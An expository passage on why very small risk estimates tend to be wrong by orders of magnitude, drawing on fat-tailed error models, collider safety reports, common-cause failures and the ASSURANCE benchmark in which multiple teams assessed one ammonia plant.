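A thousand estimates could also come from a hundred projects overseen by one regulator, each with ten independent estimates of its risk. Most of these groups of ten look similar under all three distributions, but the worst groups differ. With a spread of one decade, the lowest of ten estimates understates the risk by a median factor of 32 under normal errors, 26 under Laplace errors and 15 under Student-t errors. In one group out of twenty, the factor exceeds 370, 1,700 and 2,200 respectively.

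Fat tails also make strict limits less effective. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and ten independent estimators have log errors with a spread of one order of magnitude. The table shows the chance that at least one of them finds the risk acceptable.

| Acceptable risk | Normal | Laplace | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 73% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| 0.01% | 1.3% | 7.0% | 6.7% |
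| 0.001% | 0.03% | 1.7% | 3.0% |

The project is most likely to go ahead under the bell curve when the limit is 1%, but when the limit is 0.001%, it is about a hundred times more likely to go ahead under Student-t errors than under the bell curve. Someone who set the limit by assuming a bell curve would believe the error rate was 3 in 10,000 when it was actually 3 in 100.

A handful of estimates cannot show which distribution is right. Rojo and Ott cite a finding by Heyde and Kou that telling power-law tails from exponential ones can take tens of thousands of observations, or even hundreds of thousands, mainly because exponential tails can produce larger values than power-law tails over a wide range. The Laplace values above likewise exceed the Student-t values at 30 and 100 estimates.

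Klar examined 40 losses from wind disasters to which earlier studies had fitted a power law, with estimates of the tail index between 0.605 and 0.791. Formal tests had found no evidence against the power law. In Klar's plot, the index was 0.79 for the full data, 1.26 for the 15 largest losses and 2.89 for the ten largest. It should have stayed roughly constant if the power law were correct, so he concluded that the plot clearly argued against it, even though the data had passed the tests.

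### The gap between the lowest and second-lowest estimates

The type of tail also determines how far the lowest estimate is likely to be from the next lowest. Rojo and Ott classify tails as short, medium or long by what happens to the gap between the largest and second-largest draws as the sample grows. The gap shrinks to zero for short tails, including the normal. It settles into an exponential distribution with a fixed average for medium tails, including the exponential, and grows without limit for long tails, including every power law.

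This classification separates distributions that the theorem groups together. Rojo and Ott quote Schuster's 1984 remark that statisticians consider the normal shorter-tailed than the exponential, and the exponential shorter-tailed than the lognormal, even though all three have a Gumbel limit.

For log errors, the gap is the number of decades (factors of ten) between the lowest estimate and the next lowest. When the spread is one decade, the average gap is as follows.

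| Estimators | Normal | Laplace | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 2.7 |

Among a thousand estimates with normally distributed log errors, the lowest is typically about half the second-lowest, because many others are nearly as low. With Student-t log errors, the gap between the two lowest averages 2.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 500.

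As estimates with normally distributed log errors accumulate, the ratio of the largest understatement factor to the second-largest approaches 1, but the difference between them grows without limit. The ratio matters more for comparing estimates. If the true risk is 10%, understatement factors of 10,000 and 11,000 correspond to estimates of 0.001% and about 0.0009%, which would lead to the same decision in almost any case.

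Klar studies how much two independent draws differ when both exceed a high threshold. For tails that are at most moderately heavy, the two draws become nearly equal as the threshold rises. For power laws, the ratio between them has the same distribution at any threshold. For the heaviest tails, one draw is usually much larger than the other, even though both are enormous. Klar calls this the principle of a single huge jump and suggests the name "super heavy-tailed" for distributions that follow it, while noting that other definitions exist. His example is the log-Cauchy distribution, in which the logarithm of the variable has a fat tail with index 1. The understatement factor behaves the same way when log errors follow a Student-t distribution.

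Suppose one estimate is exactly four orders of magnitude too low and another is too low by at least that much. If errors have a spread of one order of magnitude, the second estimate is typically lower than the first by a factor of 1.4 under normal errors, 3.1 under Laplace errors and 12 under Student-t errors.

Very large gaps between the lowest estimate and the next can occur under a bell curve, but they are much rarer. When ten estimators have normal log errors with a spread of one order of magnitude, the lowest estimate is at least ten times below the second-lowest 15% of the time and at least a hundred times below it 1.1% of the time. The shares are 24% and 5.9% for Laplace errors, and 21% and 6.6% for Student-t errors. A tenfold gap is unremarkable under any of the three distributions. A hundredfold gap is about five or six times more common with the heavier tails, which affects how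 much weight an isolated low estimate deserves.

### A small share of gross errors

Very large errors don't require an unusual distribution. They can also come from occasional blunders, such as a missing failure mode, a misplaced decimal point or a model that does not apply. Suppose that 5% of analyses contain a gross error and that these errors occur independently. The chance that at least one of N analyses contains one is

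1 − 0.95^N.

This is 23% for five analyses, 40% for ten and 79% for thirty. It passes one half at fourteen.

Some gross errors overstate a risk, and those cannot produce the lowest estimate. If gross errors are equally likely to overstate or understate the risk, there is a 22% chance that at least one of ten analyses greatly understates it.

A simple version of the model shows how much this small share can affect a decision. In 95% of analyses, the log errors are normally distributed with a spread of half an order of magnitude. In the other 5%, the spread is three orders of magnitude. The true risk is 10%, and any of ten developers can go ahead alone. The first column of results assumes no gross errors, and the second assumes that 5% of analyses contain one.

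| Acceptable risk | No gross errors | 5% gross errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 12% |
| 0.01% | almost zero | 8% |
| 0.001% | almost zero | 4% |

At a limit of 1%, many of the mistaken approvals come from careful analyses that happen to be somewhat too low. At 0.1%, more than 99% of the individual estimates that pass contain a gross error, because a stricter limit quickly removes ordinary errors but does little against gross ones. At the 0.1% limit, halving the share of gross errors to 2.5% would roughly halve the 12% chance of approval, while making the careful analyses more accurate would have almost no effect.

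Over the range of errors that matters for ten or a hundred estimates, this mixture behaves more like a fat-tailed distribution than a single bell curve. Formally, however, the log error is not fat-tailed. Its far tail is that of a normal distribution with a spread of three orders of magnitude, so the largest log error has a Gumbel limit. The gross errors make up 5% of the analyses but contribute about two thirds of the variance. A sample of ten has a 60% chance of containing none of them, and the spread of its estimates would then suggest errors of only half an order of magnitude.

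Independence matters for blunders as it does for ordinary errors. If ten analyses each have an independent 5% chance of being badly wrong, the chance that at least one is badly wrong is 40%. If all ten instead rely on the same model, and that model has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, the chance falls to 5%, but the error then affects all ten.

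## Why are very small probabilities the easiest to get wrong by orders of magnitude?

A gross error does the most damage to an estimate that was tiny to begin with. Suppose a safety report puts the chance that an experiment causes a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound, as Ord and colleagues stress, so anyone who wants the overall probability must also count the cases in which the argument is flawed. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

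P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the bar means "given that".

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes one in a million, which brings the total to just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The same allowance for a flaw has almost no effect on larger estimates.

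| Reported probability | Probability allowing for a flaw | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 1 million |

Most published figures for AI belong near the top of this table. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The correction matters more when a developer reports a probability of one in a billion.

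### How often arguments fail

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues give examples of each. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, more than a hundred times below the correct figure of about 4.5 billion, because the theory of his day did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If each of the three levels has a 0.1% chance of failure, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of failure.

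Ord and colleagues take their evidence on error rates mostly from medicine. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model by Cokol and colleagues suggested the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and transcription.

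Compared with these rates, a one in a thousand chance of a flaw looks modest, but none of them measures exactly that chance. Some may be too high, because a rounding error rarely overturns a conclusion and physicists may make fewer serious mistakes than medical researchers. Retraction counts may be too low, because they exclude flaws that nobody has noticed.

The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is even harder to estimate. It is roughly the probability that a well-informed person would have given without the report's argument. If that was already one in a billion, the possibility of a flaw does not change the estimate. The thousandfold correction therefore illustrates the formula. In a real case, the size of the correction depends on this probability, which Ord and colleagues admit we have very little idea how to set.

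### Objections to the correction

Ord and colleagues say that doubt about an argument is in general as likely to lower the estimated risk as to raise it, but not when the estimate is extremely low. A reported risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, but it can rise by far more. For the same reason, doubt about an argument for near-certain disaster should lower the estimate.

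Another objection is that the doubt never ends, since any argument added to remove it could also be flawed. Their answer is that a second, independent argument still reduces the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if a tenth of each argument's chance of failing comes from flaws they share, the chance that both fail is about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

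The correction also doesn't forbid every action with a conceivable risk. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. Very small probabilities can also be reliable. Lottery organisers, for example, work with odds longer than a million to one.

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to their own paper as well. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the reported one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% chance that the answer is one in a million gives

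0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

### The collider reports

Their main test case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) began operating at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, physicists considered whether it could produce strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. Dar, De Rújula and colleagues calculated in 1999 that the probability was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

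Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step has only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%. Most errors would leave the Earth just as safe, so this is not the chance of disaster. But for the possibility of error to add less than 2 in a billion to the risk, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below about one in 1.5 million, and the 1999 calculation provides no estimate of that chance.

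A second group, Busza and colleagues, based upper bounds on the Moon's survival under cosmic rays, the high-energy particles that strike it from space. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, reports that their bounds for ten years of operation ranged from one in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, a factor of 500,000, depending on how cautious the assumptions were. In the first version of their paper, the weakest bound was about one in 10,000, which they still described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

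Dar and colleagues also misread their own result. Their bound on the risk over ten years was 2 in 100 million, and they concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Over that period the bound adds up to 1, so it is compatible with near-certain destruction. Kent also warns against the opposite mistake of treating a bound as an estimate. An upper bound doesn't show how far below it the risk lies, and if current theory is correct, the risk is exactly zero.

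Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a gap in such arguments in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that planets are rarely destroyed. They instead used the Earth's relatively late formation, reasoning that if catastrophes were frequent, most civilisations would have arisen earlier. This gave a bound of at most one natural catastrophe per billion years. They then assumed that accelerators are at least a thousand times less likely than nature to trigger one, which gave a bound for accelerators of one in a trillion per year.

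Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the correction itself contained "a fundamental error". If planets face a constant danger only after they form, their chance of surviving a given time does not depend on when they formed, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence about the danger. He added that under the most cautious assumptions the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten, which alone makes the bound a hundred times weaker. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes. They use the Earth's formation date for vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which could wipe out a region before its planets formed. They keep the bound of one in a trillion.

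The same questions arose over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where the main worry was microscopic black holes. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, concluded for CERN that these presented "no conceivable danger". Ord and colleagues examined how much confidence in the safety argument it would take to accept that. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a risk of about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason for such confidence and called for further analysis, without claiming that the collider was dangerous. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) also concludes that the upper bound on the LHC's risk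 comes mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

The physics behind the CERN review was stronger than a single chain of reasoning. Giddings and Mangano argued that black holes would decay, that any stable ones would keep an electric charge and so stop harmlessly inside the Earth, and that if both claims failed, the survival of dense stars would still rule out rapid destruction. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers cases in which the previous one fails. The arguments may still share assumptions. Kent had raised that problem for RHIC, where the astronomical bounds relied partly on the theory they were meant to back up.

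Some caveats disappeared as the results reached a wider audience. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) quotes Giddings and Mangano conceding they could not guarantee that the Earth would trap black holes made by cosmic rays "in all scenarios". The CERN review still cited the Earth's survival as reassurance, though it also discussed the dense stars that would trap such black holes. A CERN committee then called the review "proof".

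High stakes make the problem worse because they call for smaller probabilities. Kent starts from British radiation rules, under which a yearly risk above one in a million is unacceptable for an accident that would kill about five people. The same standard, applied to an accident that would kill everyone, requires a yearly risk below about 10⁻¹⁵. In his earlier paper *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he called even a one in a million chance of error alarmingly high for an argument meant to exclude global catastrophe. An argument with that chance of error could meet the 10⁻¹⁵ standard only if the chance of disaster were below one in a billion when the argument is wrong.

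### Long products

Analysts often estimate a very small probability by multiplying several larger ones, as they do for the chance that an influenza virus escapes from a laboratory and starts a pandemic. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the factors' log errors add.

Suppose that each of ten factors is uncertain by a factor of two, meaning that its log error has a standard deviation of log₁₀ 2, or 0.30 decades. If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the product has a standard deviation of

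√10 × 0.30 = 0.95 decades,

a factor of about nine. If all ten errors go in the same direction by the same amount, the standard deviation is 10 × 0.30 = 3.0 decades, a factor of about a thousand. In general, for m factors whose log errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, it is

0.30 × √(m + m × (m − 1) × ρ).

For ten factors, a correlation of only 0.2 raises it from 0.95 to 1.6 decades, a factor of 39.

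Estimating a smaller probability tends to require multiplying more factors, which makes the error larger. If every factor is one in ten, multiplying two of them gives one in a hundred, and the error has a standard deviation between 0.43 and 0.60 decades (factors of ten). Multiplying ten of them gives one in ten billion, and the standard deviation is between 0.95 and 3.0 decades.

Errors in the factors may be correlated because one person chose all the numbers or drew them from the same data. Someone who hopes to show that a project is safe may also set each factor slightly too low. If each of ten factors is half what it should be, no single figure looks unreasonable, but the product is too low by a factor of 1,024.

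Multiplying many factors also helps to justify a lognormal model of errors, because the central limit theorem makes the sum of the log errors approximately normal when they are independent and none dominates. Under this model, the lowest of ten independent estimates is typically about 29 times too low if their spread is 0.95 decades, and about 280 times too low if it is 1.6 decades.

### Safeguards that fail together

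Multiplication goes wrong in another way when it treats related events as independent. Suppose a plant has three safeguards, each of which fails once in a thousand demands. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion demands. Now suppose that 1% of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. If p is the failure rate of one safeguard and β is the share of its failures with a common cause, the chance that all three fail is approximately

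β × p + ((1 − β) × p)³.

With p at one in a thousand and β at 1%, this is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure calculated by assuming independence, even though the estimate for each safeguard was exactly right. A fourth identical safeguard would reduce that figure to one in a trillion but leave the actual risk at about one in 100,000.

Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure. One occurred in 1989 on United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10 with three independent hydraulic systems for moving its control surfaces. Design engineers had calculated that all three would fail about once every 300 years, according to an aviation safety expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Flying*. The blog Lessons From The Flight Deck gives the calculated figure as roughly one in a billion flight hours. According to the blog, a disk in the tail engine burst because of a defect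 from its manufacture 18 years earlier, and the fragments cut the lines of all three systems, which ran within a few feet of each other behind the engine.

If complete failures happened once in 300 years, the chance of at least one during the DC-10's first 18 or so years of service was 6%, so one such accident does not refute that rate. The layout of the pipes is a better reason to distrust the calculation, because one engine failure was enough to disable all the hydraulic systems. Albright (2015), in *case study united airlines 232*, therefore blames the official approach to certifying aircraft more than the maintenance staff who missed the defect.

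In *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation warns its inspectors that safeguards may share a power supply, a location or a design weakness, and that adding more of them does not raise reliability indefinitely. Designers can reduce the problem by using different types of equipment or by putting fire barriers between backup generators. Inspectors should also expect a cut-off on the reliability that a plant may claim for redundant equipment. With a cut-off of one in 100,000, a calculated failure probability of one in a billion would count as one in 100,000.

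### Far into the tail

Analysts sometimes have plenty of data on ordinary events and extend a curve to events that nobody has seen. Suppose an engineer assumes that the loads on a structure are normally distributed and estimates that it fails under any load more than six standard deviations above average. *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) gives the probability of a normally distributed value at least that far above average as one in 1.01 billion, compared with one in 3.48 million for five standard deviations. If the true standard deviation is 20% larger than the engineer thought, the failure point is only five standard deviations above average, and failure is about 290 times more likely than estimated.

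The same 20% mistake does far less harm closer to the average.

| Assumed distance from the average | Calculated probability | Actual probability | Understatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 4.8% | 2.1 |
| 4 standard deviations | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 2,300 | 14 |
| 6 standard deviations | 1 in 1.0 billion | 1 in 3.5 million | 290 |
| 10 standard deviations | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ | 1 in 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 5 million |

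The factor grows so quickly because the logarithm of a normal tail probability falls roughly with the square of the distance.

An analyst who enters a best guess for the standard deviation and ignores the uncertainty around it will understate a remote risk, even if the guess is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose the engineer knows that the true standard deviation is equally likely to be 1.2 times larger or 1.2 times smaller than the assumed one. The failure point is then either 5 or 7.2 standard deviations away. The average of the two failure probabilities is about one in 7 million, almost all of it from the first case, and is 145 times the six-sigma figure. If the failure point were assumed to be only two standard deviations away, the same uncertainty would raise the probability by just 23%.

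The assumption of a normal distribution may also be wrong. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) compares a normal distribution with a Student-t distribution with tail index 2 and the same scale. A ten-sigma event has a probability of about one in 10²³ under the normal distribution and one in 203 under the Student-t. Partners in the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had called its collapse a ten-sigma event. Taleb shows that if the Student-t is the only alternative, even someone who had been 99.9999% sure of the normal distribution should abandon it after seeing such an event.

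In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's finance chief said that the bank had seen 25-sigma moves "several days in a row". Commentators suggested that such an event should occur once in 100,000 years. Dowd and colleagues calculated that under a normal distribution it would take about 10¹³⁵ years, so the commentators were wrong by 130 orders of magnitude. In an informal poll of students and staff at Nottingham University Business School, nobody had any idea how long it would take. The bank's model was almost certainly wrong too.

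Mistakes are also hard to notice in numbers this small. To find the chance of two such days in a row, Dowd and colleagues square the daily probability from their table but drop its percentage sign, so their answer, about 9 × 10⁻²⁷², is 10,000 times too high.

### Too few trials to check

Frequent events expose a bad estimate quickly, but rare ones don't. If an event has a probability of p in each trial, the chance that n independent trials pass without it is

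(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−n × p).

If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of not seeing it in n independent trials falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the resulting rule to surgeons. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. A surgeon with a hundred operations and no deaths can therefore rule out a death rate well above 3% but not one of 2%.

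Supporting a claim of one in a million in this way would take about three million trials without an event. With a shorter record, even a large error can go unnoticed. If the true probability were one in 10,000, the claim would be a hundred times too low, but a thousand trials would still pass without an event 90% of the time.

When no events have been observed, the best estimate of a probability depends heavily on what the analyst assumed beforehand. After a hundred trials without an event, three standard ways of expressing initial ignorance give average estimates of 0.98%, 0.50% and exactly zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) therefore recommends using all the available information about the risk from the start. It also warns that cautious upper limits can cause problems in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes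 a related point about multiplying such limits. If three safeguards have each passed a hundred tests, the 3/n rule gives each an upper limit of 3%, and the three limits multiply to 27 in a million. An estimate of 1% for each would give one in a million. The 3/n rule can thus exaggerate a risk when analysts multiply many of its limits together.

Ellis and colleagues estimate that cosmic rays have already repeated the LHC's whole experimental programme about 100,000 times on the Earth, a billion times on the Sun and 10³¹ times in the visible universe. If these natural collisions are equivalent to the LHC's, the 3/n rule limits the risk per programme to 3 in 100,000, 3 in a billion and 3 in 10³¹. However, they acknowledge a difference. New heavy particles from cosmic rays would usually be moving fast, while those from the LHC would tend to be slow and so might stay in the Earth. The strength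 of the last bound therefore depends on the argument for equivalence, and counting more stars does not make that argument more reliable. The LHC's own record adds little, since fifteen years without a disaster would by themselves limit the annual risk only to about 18%.

A test may not show which estimate of a very small probability is right. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly accepted a chance of about 3 in a million that the first atomic bomb tests would cause a global catastrophe. Kent found no calculation that could have produced this figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up and set it far too high. The tests went ahead without a catastrophe, but that outcome was 99.9997% likely if Compton was right and practically certain if Bethe was.

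Computer simulation can replace some of the missing trials, but it has the same difficulty. With 256,000 ordinary simulated trials, the standard error is about 2% of the true value for a probability of one in a hundred and 20% for one in 10,000. For one in a million, there is a 77% chance that the event never appears. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) reports the same pattern for a more efficient method, with uncertainty widening under a fixed budget as failures become rarer. Feedback improves when a model also predicts smaller, more common accidents, because analysts can compare those predictions with what happens, as Ord and colleagues note. A simulation only shows what the model implies, so it cannot reveal a failure that the model leaves out.

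### Room to be too low

No probability can exceed 100%, which limits the factor by which an estimate can be too high but not the factor by which it can be too low. If the true probability is 50%, an estimate can be at most twice as large, but it can also be a thousand or a billion times too small.

Because a probability cannot exceed 1, an estimate can be too low by a factor of at most 1 divided by the estimate. A developer who reports a 30% risk cannot have understated it by more than a factor of 3.3, but one who reports a one-in-a-million risk could have understated it by a factor of up to a million. Among several estimates of the same risk, the lowest could therefore be too low by the largest factor.

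The asymmetry disappears in log odds, which have no upper limit, but it remains in expected deaths. If the true risk is 50%, an estimate of 99.99% overstates expected deaths only twofold, while an estimate of 0.01% understates them 5,000-fold.

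## How large have the errors been in engineering and measurement?

The lowest of ten estimates is typically six times too low if errors have a spread of a factor of about three, and 1,200 times too low if the spread is a factor of 100. Engineering provides some of the best evidence on which spread is realistic, because several teams have occasionally analysed the same plant independently.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

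*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the most detailed of these comparisons, a European project called ASSURANCE that ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven experienced teams, including Britain's Health and Safety Executive and the Dutch research organisation TNO, analysed a real ammonia store. It had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a loading station for trucks. The teams worked from the same documents, visited the site once and shared the answers to their questions. Each then used its own methods to assess the same eleven accidents.

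Six teams calculated how often each accident would happen. The table shows the ratio of the highest frequency to the lowest. The coordinators then set some of the assumptions, such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

| Accident | Highest ÷ lowest, own assumptions | Highest ÷ lowest, common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Major leak from the 8-inch feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
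| Break in a 4-inch pipe | 12 | 19 |
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 20-inch pipe | 100 | 15 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Rupture of the ship unloading arm | 1,400 | 620 |
| Rupture of the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a ship's tank | 250 | 250 |
| Rupture of the refrigerated tank | 100 | 50 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
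| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

At first, one team estimated that the truck unloading arm would rupture once in 270 years, and another estimated once in 6.7 million years. If a regulator had required that this accident happen no more than once in a million years, two of the six analyses would have passed.

Over all eleven accidents, the published figures imply a standard deviation between teams of about 1.1 orders of magnitude at first and 0.85 with common assumptions. The lowest estimate for an accident was on average nearly 20 times below the teams' geometric mean (the average taken on a log scale), or about seven times below it with common assumptions. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining range as basically one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck unloading arm, but their table also shows larger ranges for the ship unloading arm and the truck's tank.

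Much of the disagreement came from ordinary choices. One team considered 10 metres of the feed pipe and another considered 1,000. For the 10-inch pipe, one team assumed 8,000 hours of use a year and another assumed 20, which explains much of the original 20,000-fold gap. For the refrigerated tank, two teams used the same data source but took figures that differed by a factor of 50. Teams also differed over which causes of failure to include.

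The highest estimate for the truck unloading arm is an outlier, but it isn't necessarily wrong. The team that produced it considered four ways for the connection to fail: a broken arm, a truck that moved, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. Generic failure data existed only for the broken arm, so the team guessed the frequencies of the other three, and those guesses made up most of its estimate. Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic and note that discarding it would narrow the range to one to two orders of magnitude. But nobody knows the true frequency, and if trucks do sometimes drive off while connected, the estimates from the five teams that agreed more closely may all be far too low.

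The teams also tended to lean the same way from one accident to the next. In the original figures, the same team gave the highest frequency for nine of the eleven accidents, and another gave the lowest or joint lowest for six. The team that gave the lowest frequency for one accident would probably give a low one for the next, so a company that could choose its analyst to get low estimates would not need to search again for each new project.

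Lauridsen and colleagues found much better agreement on ranking. The six teams largely agreed on which accidents were most likely, and all put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely. Ranking is easier because a team that makes every frequency ten times too low still gets the order right. It is also less useful to someone deciding whether a single risk is acceptable. The agreement on ranking weakened under the common assumptions, when one team raised its estimate for the tank rupture more than 600-fold, above its estimates for several other accidents.

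Unlike the others, the seventh team counted how many independent events would have to coincide to cause each accident. It put the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship unloading arm among the least likely, nearly the reverse of the other teams' order. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute this to the method, which does not account for how strong each safeguard is.

The teams disagreed about the consequences of accidents as well as their frequency. One team estimated that ammonia from a pressurised tank that ruptured in unfavourable weather could kill people up to 570 metres away, while another estimated 3,800 metres. Estimates of how many people would be affected by an accident with a frequency of once in 100,000 years ranged from 20 to 2,000, even though the teams used the same invented population around the plant.

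ASSURANCE followed a similar exercise in 1988–1990 with eleven teams. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, report that the earlier exercise found very large differences but could not trace their sources in enough detail. In a still earlier European exercise, on the reliability of technical systems, individual teams gave error ranges significantly narrower than the range of all the teams' best estimates, according to Lauridsen and colleagues, who cite a 1986 paper by Amendola.

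That result shows overconfidence even though the true value is unknown. Suppose one team estimates a probability of 1 in 1,000, another estimates 1 in 100,000, and each claims to be right within a factor of three. Their ranges don't overlap, so at least one team must be wrong by more than it allowed for.

### Agreement from common rules

Prescribed methods can reduce the disagreement considerably. *Benchmark risk analysis models* (Ale, Golbach and colleagues, 2002) compared five sets of tools available in the Netherlands on one hypothetical plant. The participants were supposed to follow the "coloured books", the Dutch guidelines for risk analysis. All of them deviated from the books in some respect, because of their software, for convenience or on principle, but their results still lay largely within one order of magnitude. The differences were larger where the guidelines were less developed.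 Ale and colleagues thought further improvement would be difficult unless the law required analysts to follow the books.

When five values are drawn from a bell curve, the highest is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the lowest. A tenfold range among five estimates therefore suggests a standard deviation of about 0.43 decades, where a decade is a factor of ten. The lowest estimate would then typically be about a third of the group's central value, compared with about a fifteenth if the standard deviation were one decade.

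The group's centre can still be wrong. If the individual analyses really had errors of one decade, but differed from each other by only 0.43 decades, the standard deviation of their shared error would be

√(1 − 0.43²) ≈ 0.90 decades,

a factor of eight. Prescribed methods may also make every analysis more accurate, for example by replacing poor failure data with better data. The range of results would look the same in both cases.

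In ASSURANCE, when the coordinators fixed the length of the feed pipe at 10 metres and its use at 8,000 hours a year, three of the six teams gave exactly the same frequency for a major leak, 9 in 10 million years. These three results provide little more evidence than one, because all three teams had started from nearly the same generic rate, about one failure a year per 10 million metres of pipe. Multiplying this rate by 10 metres and by the share of the year in use gives their answer.

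*EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, a shorter account of the project by Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, recommends standard approaches and common sources of failure data for Europe. This would make it harder to get a low risk estimate by choosing a lenient analyst, but errors in the common data would affect more analyses.

Risk assessors share fewer established methods for newer technologies. In *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods*, Ham, Marangon and colleagues compare how nine organisations assessed an imaginary hydrogen refuelling station. One group placed more than 20 scenarios in the red zone of its risk matrix, a chart that combines likelihood and severity. Another placed every scenario in the green zone, where no further safety measures are needed. Some of this disagreement was only apparent, because the groups had divided the axes differently,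 but they also disagreed about basic quantities. The assumed chance that escaping hydrogen would not ignite ranged from 0 to 85%, so the chance of a fire or explosion after a leak differed by a factor of up to seven, apart from any disagreement about how often leaks occur.

### From disagreement to error

Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) argue in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* that disagreement between teams limits how accurate their method can be, but that agreement does not show the method is accurate. They add that an analyst can conclude that a risk is acceptable only if the error is smaller than the gap between the estimate and the limit. Their example is a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that put the risk from two reactors a factor of ten below the target. An error larger than that could have reversed the conclusion, and the ASSURANCE teams often differed by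 more than a factor of ten.

Direct evidence on the accuracy of quantitative risk analyses is scarce. Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017), in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, note that academics have studied the validity of these analyses much less than industries have used them. Some evidence that has been cited is weak. Fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that can cause an accident, have been said to underestimate risk "often by many orders of magnitude". Rae and colleagues traced this claim to an earlier work that had offered it only as a hypothetical. Fault trees may well underestimate risk, but that work is not evidence that they do.

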